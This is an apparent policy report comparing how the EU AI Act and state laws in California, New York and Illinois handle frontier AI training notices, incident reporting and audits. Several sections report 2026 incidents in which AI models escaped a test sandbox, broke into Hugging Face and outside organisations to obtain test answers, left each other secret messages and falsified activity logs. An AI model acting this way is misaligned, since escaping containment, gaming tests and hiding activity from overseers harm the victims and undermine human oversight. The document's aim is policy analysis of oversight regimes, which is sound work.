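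Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the power to evaluate models applies before their release. An Article 52 notice makes this power more useful because the AI Office learns from it which models to prepare for. But the strongest measures restrict access to the European market, so a company that had withdrawn a model from sale in Europe could keep training it elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised another limitation in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. A developer can reply that it has fixed the problem, or shut the model down and switched to a different one.

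The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe puts the whole office at 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety. Outsiders can also give the office information through a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The whistleblower tool could help uncover an unreported training run, because an employee is more likely than an official to know about one. Commenters on the 2024 US proposal wanted it to include a similar channel.

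The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, did not change the notification procedure in Article 52. The Commission's online text of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none are in that article. The main changes, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, were to postpone the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026.

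### Enforcement up to December 2026

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list would not necessarily show how each model came to be classified or when its developer notified the Commission. News coverage up to early December 2026 covers information requests and incidents, but does not identify any model that a developer has notified to the Commission or that the Commission has designated.

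Even so, the Commission has probably received some notices. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. The office must therefore have had some idea which providers belonged in that group. Notices are the obvious source, although the office could also have used public estimates of training compute.

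The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. They covered how developers protect their models, let outsiders test them and monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices*.

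Several incidents in 2026 raised the question of whether these powers apply to models still in testing. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report the AI Act required. OpenAI did notify the EU of a July incident in which its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

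*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press reports. In November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

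Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers unreleased models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market, which makes its application to unreleased models uncertain. The Commission maintains that the risk duties apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the developer retires the model.

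Article 52 supports the Commission's view. It requires a developer to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will meet the condition, which would make little sense if the Act had no effect before release. But this argument applies only to models that a developer intends to put on the EU market. A developer could say that it was training a model purely for research and had not decided whether to offer it in Europe. On the narrower reading, it would not have to submit a notice or an incident report until it decided to do so. A company's staff could then use its most capable model for months without the company reporting it.

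The Commission has not yet tested its reading in a formal case. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the Act's research exemption. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing both companies' replies.

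## California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has no equivalent of the European two-week notice. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each model they release, send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their own use of their models, and report certain serious incidents. A developer can meet all four duties without telling the state that it is planning or has started a training run. The summaries of internal use come closest to advance notice because they can describe an unreleased model.

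### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same compute threshold as the 2023 US order. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or other material changes. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to pass the threshold. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

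A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a sufficiently large run, before the run reaches 10^26 operations, but it does not have to tell anyone about its new status. If it has already trained a model above the threshold, another run does not change its status.

The revenue test leaves a gap. A new laboratory could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and use it internally for a year while earning almost no revenue. It would have to report critical incidents, but it would not have to adopt a safety framework or send the state summaries of internal use.

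CSIS notes that SB 53 binds only model developers, whereas SB 1047, the vetoed bill that came before it, also covered compute providers and auditors. California officials therefore have no second source for checking a developer's account of its training.

### What developers publish

Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

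- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company chooses its own standards, but it must then follow them, and the state can sue if it doesn't. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, so it need not mention any particular training run.

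A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. Every frontier developer has to give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The report does not have to include the training compute, the dates of the run or the number of parameters. Developers can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years.

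SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but giving an outside evaluator access does not count. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff therefore never has to publish a transparency report on it.

### What developers send to the state

The other two duties involve filings with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters.

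A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives the office in writing. Suppose a developer finishes a training run on 1 June, lets its engineers use the model that week and assesses the risks before the end of the month. On a quarterly schedule, the office could receive the summary in early July. If the company released the model in October, the state would have known of it about three months before the public, but only after the training run had ended.

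Even that depends on the developer having carried out an assessment, because the duty covers "any assessment" and sets no minimum content. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a duty of this type rewards companies for assessing risks less rigorously or not at all. The framework partly solves this problem, because a large developer must describe in it how it assesses the risks of internal use, and breaks the law if it doesn't do what it described. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can promise very little.

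The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* mostly praises the law, but warns that companies will file summaries every quarter even when nothing has changed, and that the state may end up with paperwork that does not improve its understanding of the risks. The law's flexible schedule lets companies file less often, but it does not make the summaries more informative.

**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

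- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such deception

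The injury requirement excludes some events that a government would probably want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft to California, although the theft would count as a serious incident in the EU.

The report can be very short. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

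### What the Office of Emergency Services can do

Developers submit both kinds of filing through a secure portal of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can also report incidents there. Cal OES must review developers' incident reports and may review the public's. Cal OES or the state attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

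The rules for internal-use summaries are stricter. Only staff with a specific need to know may see them, and the provision on passing reports to other bodies does not mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing. They argue that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and that states often lack the expertise to act on such information. If a company described a worrying new ability in a summary, the office would have no express authority under SB 53 to pass the summary to the federal agencies best placed to respond.

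Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

SB 53 does not give the office the power to demand information from a developer or test its models, as the European Commission can, or to delay a release. The main sanction is a civil penalty, which the attorney general can seek in court.

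From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register, gives the same date for the first report. The office must anonymise and aggregate the information, which will be difficult if only a few companies report incidents. The annual report covers only incidents, so legislators will not learn from it what developers have disclosed about internal use.

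The state's Department of Technology must report separately by the same date on whether the law's definitions still fit frontier AI. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes, which the Legislature would have to pass.

The office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to those rules or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard doesn't have to require any report to California. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard counts as complying with the state's incident rules as long as it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, the developer violates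 SB 53.

This option would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. However, it could leave California with no incident reports of its own, and the state would depend on the federal government to share what it received. Companies would still have to send internal-use summaries, because that duty is in a different section of the law.

### How the bill narrowed

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at such a law. The first, SB 1047, would have required frontier developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and maintain a way to shut a model down. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom opposing the bill and calling its concerns "hypothetical" (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Newsom vetoed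 it in late September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The following month, Wiener expanded SB 53, which had been a smaller bill, to put the recommendations into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

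Legislators then scaled back the bill again in negotiations with the governor's office and the industry. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection from the bill's last week in the Legislature, lists the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

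Two of the changes directly reduced what the state and the public would learn. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services. Legislators also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that result in harm. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

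### The Hugging Face breach

The limits of the incident rules became clear within seven months of the law taking effect. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking skills in an isolated environment, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. At least one of them was unreleased.

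OpenAI did not have to report the breach to California, according to state officials. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Pho that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

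Arnold and Llerena reached a similar conclusion in July by going through the definition. The categories for stolen weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control all require actual harm, and the breach had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage. The remaining category, deception of the developer, applies only if several conditions are all met.

One condition is that the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill and was not supposed to involve a real company.

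Another condition is that the model used deceptive techniques. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Pho's account, outside investigators reported in late August, after Snow's testimony, that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than the state had when it first judged the case.

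The remaining condition, that the incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with limited damage to be far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the agents had done both. It is reasonable to argue that OpenAI should have reported the breach once there was evidence of deception, but the law's wording leaves developers plenty of room to decide otherwise.

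Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53 makes a developer decide whether an incident involved deception or increased a risk before it has any duty to send officials the details. Officials often need those details to make that judgment. A rule requiring reports of any unexpected escape from a test environment would avoid this circularity.

A mandatory report on the breach would also have contained little. OpenAI would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had received or how long it took to notice the breach, all of which Arnold and Llerena consider important for judging how worried to be. OpenAI voluntarily told the public more than the state's form would have required, but it chose what to include, and another company could have published nothing.

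The 15-day deadline is also weak because it starts only when a developer discovers the incident. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Anthropic's witness testified at the August hearing that the company found its own models' intrusions into three outside organisations only when OpenAI's disclosure led it to review 141,000 test logs, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). SB 53 does not require developers to conduct such a review.

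### OpenAI's request and the Legislature's response

On 21 August, OpenAI publicly asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

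OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face breach because it includes conduct that could cause harm, even if no one was hurt. But it would not obviously cover a model that deceived its developer or sabotaged the company's own research without affecting an outside organisation.

The request reversed OpenAI's position, as the company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports one explanation from Darren Kimura, a technology executive, which is that OpenAI can absorb the cost of additional safeguards but some competitors may not be able to. This may well be part of the motive, but it is not a strong argument against the proposal, because any company that can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can afford to watch what its models do during tests.

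California did not change SB 53 in 2026. The Legislature's session ended on 31 August, ten days after OpenAI's post. Legislators passed two bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a framework for independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The bills could eventually provide some of the outside checking that SB 53 lost in negotiations, but they do not lower its threshold for reporting incidents.

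More changes are likely in 2027. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on AI safety. According to Leathley (2026), *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a "comprehensive" package of bills as soon as the Legislature returned, speaking at an oversight hearing on 27 October. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the OpenAI breach.

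### The dispute over "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, gives the fullest defence of the law's design. It describes a dilemma in which early rules may lock in ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing the evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim.

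GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief by Zaheed Kara published two months earlier, is much more critical of the existing laws. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, points out that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. Its main example is the Hugging Face breach, which California's threshold excluded. The EU received a notification, but EU law does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

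GovAI mainly proposes requiring developers to report near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The proposal would also cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious ones. GovAI's other recommendations address practical problems that the breach exposed. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an AI agent to the company that runs it, and plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that the fix was made. A trial "safe harbour" would protect companies that report early and candidly.

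The two documents differ less than their tone suggests. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and to strengthen its ability to evaluate models. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and accept that more should follow. Their case for starting with a modest law is sensible, because a state that has never handled AI incident reports has much to learn about sorting and interpreting them. But a law meant to generate evidence should at least have required a report on the Hugging Face breach, one of the most informative AI incidents of the year.

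The "verify" half of the design is weaker still. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argued within two months of the signing that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Because the internal-use summaries are confidential, even the chair of the responsible committee has no clear right to see whether companies have filed useful ones.

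Whistleblowers could help with verification. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general. For these employees, the law's definition of an incident also includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage but no injury. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or most other employees, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

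The Carnegie report has close ties to the institutions it discusses. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and two co-authors also worked on the 2025 report that first proposed "trust but verify". Since contributing, one author has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group to OpenAI. The writers know the law unusually well but are not neutral judges of its basic design.

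Neither GovAI's seven recommendations nor OpenAI's amendment would require a developer to announce a training run in advance. Both would extend the law to cover the training period, but the state would still learn of a run only if something went wrong during it.

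## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. The statement describes the company and its owners but need not mention a training run. Illinois copied much of SB 53 and also requires regular outside audits, which California's legislators had dropped.

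### The bill Hochul signed in December 2025

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has had two quite different versions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first in December 2025. It required developers to adopt safety protocols before releasing a model and to give those protocols to state authorities, according to *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill would also have barred releases that posed certain risks, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained while the bill was pending.

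This version of the RAISE Act covered companies based on their compute spending, whereas California's law uses revenue. It addressed "critical harm". *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, puts the threshold for such harm at harm to 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

The first version also defined reportable incidents more broadly. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. None of these requires an injury. A technical control plainly failed when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, so the first version would have given New York a much stronger claim to a report on that breach than SB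 53 gave California.

Hochul signed the bill on the condition that lawmakers would amend it afterwards (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Carnegie Endowment (2026) suspects a more political motive, that she favored California's approach because it seemed less likely to provoke the industry. Both explanations could be true. The White House had also just issued an executive order threatening states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband funding over their AI laws, so Hochul had some reason to prefer a text that another large state had already adopted.

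### The amendment of March 2026

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals and replaces the December article and sets 1 January 2027 as the effective date. The new article takes its main definitions from SB 53, including the threshold of 10^26 operations, the $500 million revenue test and the four kinds of critical safety incident. Developers that already publish a safety framework and transparency reports for California can largely reuse them.

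New York adopted California's definitions and its rule that a developer must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if they cause death or injury. This rule fits badly with the amendment's findings, in which legislators explain that incident reports will help the government monitor the emergence of dangerous capabilities. A developer would usually not have to file an incident report about a model that acquired such a capability in training but hurt nobody. The state might still learn of the capability from the developer's confidential summary of risks from internal use, which New York also requires.

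### A statement about the company

The disclosure statement has no counterpart in SB 53. A large frontier developer must file it with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. It must give:

- its identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York
- its major owners
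- three contacts, the first of whom handles official inquiries

A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or owned that much at any time in the previous five years, while a publicly traded developer need only name owners of 50% or more. An investor with a 20% stake would therefore appear in the statement while the developer was private but could be left out after it went public.

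The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or the reported information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

The Act requires registration rather than a licence, so the office cannot refuse a statement because it considers a planned model dangerous. If a developer fails to file, the office can impose a daily penalty after a hearing.

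Suppose a company files a statement on 15 December 2026. It starts one frontier run in March 2027 and another in October, releases the first model, and keeps the second for its own engineers. If its owners, addresses and contacts stay the same, and it does not sell either model, its next statement is due in December 2028. The office would learn nothing about either run from the registration, though it would have a telephone number to call if it heard about them another way.

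A company's first filing could reveal a little more. As in California, a company becomes a frontier developer only when it starts a sufficiently large training run, so appearing on the public list would suggest that it had started one or was about to. This can happen only once per company, and the developers most likely to train the next leading model should already be on the list.

Even a newcomer might not have to file before training. The Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company with no other frontier model in the state could train its first one in Texas and wait to file until it was ready to offer the model to New Yorkers. If it used the model only in Texas, New York's law would not apply to it. Established developers are less able to delay filing, because they need a current statement for the models they already offer in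 New York.

Large developers must also fund the office. The department charges each of them a pro rata share of its costs of administering the Act, and a developer that does not pay may not operate a frontier model in the state. The Act does not set a budget or a formula for dividing it. Because so few companies are above the threshold, each could face a substantial bill, though it would be small compared with the cost of a frontier run. With this funding, the office should at least not have to depend on the state's general budget for every new employee.

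### Seventy-two hours

A frontier developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has. It therefore cannot postpone the deadline by leaving an internal investigation open. California allows 15 days from discovery.

The shorter deadline helps only when the developer knows about the incident. A 72-hour rule would not have made Anthropic review its test logs sooner. The initial report can also be as brief as the one California requires.

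New York improves on SB 53 by letting officials share more of the filings. The office may pass both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the state attorney general. California's provisions on sharing cover incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries. New York officials would have clear authority to send a worrying summary to the federal government, which largely meets Arnold and Llerena's objection to California's restrictions.

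New York's office also has more control over the schedule. Developers in both states send these summaries every three months unless they propose another reasonable interval, but in New York the office must agree to that interval.

Like California, New York may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. A developer that chooses the federal standard must send New York a copy of each report when it sends the report to the federal government. New York would therefore keep receiving incident reports, whereas California could stop receiving them under its equivalent provision.

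The Carnegie Endowment notes that the final RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protections for staff at AI companies, probably because New York's general law may already cover them.

### The new office and its power to write rules

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) administers the Act. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, just over three months before the deadline for large developers to register, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The office had opened registration by mid-November, and developers must complete it by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November.

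These were steps to implement the existing Act, and neither announcement proposed new reporting rules. However, the office may adopt regulations to implement the Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act's three examples are information gathered after a critical incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and the delivery of safety frameworks directly to the office.

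A rule on post-incident information could fix one of the main weaknesses of the California model. The office could ask for the details that Arnold and Llerena found missing from California's incident reports, such as how secure the test environment was.

The office might be able to require notice of training runs. The examples in the Act are not exhaustive, and a separate clause requires the disclosure statement to contain "all the information required by the office". If the office required developers to list current and planned frontier runs, a new run would arguably be a material change, and the developer would have to update its statement. New York could then have something close to the notice in the 2024 federal proposal without passing another law.

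A developer could reasonably object to such a rule because every item that legislators required in the statement concerns the company. A court might conclude that the office can fill in details of that kind but cannot use a corporate registration to require reports on research plans. The general power to add reporting requirements is probably the safer legal basis, because it expressly covers information that promotes safety.

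Hochul said in September that the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported. The state would probably need new legislation for this, rather than regulation alone, because a mandatory shutdown mechanism is neither a reporting requirement nor an obvious way to implement one.

The choice of a financial regulator may have a practical advantage. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential safety reports with other states. The Act broadly permits sending reports to other government bodies, which supports the idea. But every state with access would be another place from which someone could steal descriptions of unreleased models.

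DIGIT will also need people who can judge what developers send it. In November Hochul established a state research centre to examine whether AI systems are secure, can produce dangerous results or can be manipulated, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Its researchers could help DIGIT, which had its first full-time employee only two months earlier, but the RAISE Act gives the state no right to test a developer's unreleased models.

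### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) finds its scope and substance very similar to those of the California and New York laws, with the prominent exception of its audit provisions. Like those laws, the Act relies on published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, so a developer can expect to file little or nothing specifically about a training run still under way.

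The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security administers the law in consultation with the state attorney general, according to KPMG's *State AI safety laws*. Under the bill legislators passed in May, developers must report critical safety incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. They must also tell law enforcement if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72-hour deadline is the same as New York's, but the agency receiving the reports is more like California's, since it normally prepares for disasters.

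Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. For a developer that first qualifies on 1 December 2027, it would begin on 29 February 2028.

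An audit could show whether companies were complying at all, a question that troubled California's legislators at their August hearing. An auditor can compare what a developer promised in its framework with what its staff did, including how they tested and protected an unreleased model, if the framework covered those subjects.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so the audit's value depends heavily on how strictly Illinois enforces independence. The auditor also judges the developer largely against its own framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. And because the audit is annual, an auditor might first look at a model months after its training run had ended.

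It is also unclear how much the state will learn from the audit results. On Wilson Sonsini's reading, the developer publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. If so, officials would receive no more detail than the public. Companies have good reasons not to publish some findings, such as weaknesses in the protection of model weights, but a government would particularly want to see those findings.

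Illinois makes two smaller changes. Large developers must make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies. The law also creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In this respect it resembles California's law more than New York's.

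OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups warned about liability, unclear standards and the effect on open-source work. The concern about standards matters most for the audit, because two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a company had followed a vaguely worded framework.

### The three laws together

The main differences for a developer that operates in all three states are these:

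| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| What a substitute federal standard must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Incident reporting, risk assessment and audits |

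The last row matters if the federal government adopts its own rules. A federal incident-reporting rule could satisfy the equivalent duty in California and New York, but Illinois would also require the federal standard to match its rules on risk assessments and outside audits. Meeting such a standard could replace more of a developer's state obligations in Illinois than elsewhere, but the Illinois option has little practical use until a federal standard is that demanding.

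Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork of state laws. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the laws look intentionally coordinated, and their texts mostly support Dunne's view. A company can build one compliance programme around New York's incident deadline and the Illinois audit, then add the New York registration. The duplication is modest and consists mainly of sending similar documents to three different offices.

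*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, likewise groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The term "transparency" fits the published frameworks better than it fits New York's registration, which requires a company to disclose its ownership to the state but not its next training run.

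Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Few leading developers could afford to withdraw from all three, so these rules are likely to shape what companies do elsewhere in the US. For example, when a developer commissions an audit for Illinois, the auditor will examine the same framework that the developer publishes for customers in every other state.

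## US federal review and incident reporting in 2026

President Trump revoked the 2023 order that had required developers to report their training plans, and Congress passed no law to replace it. In 2026 the White House began asking developers for information again. An executive order in June invited them to show the government new models early, and an accord in September added pledges about safety controls. In October, a task force announced that reporting incidents was mandatory.

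### Early access under the June order

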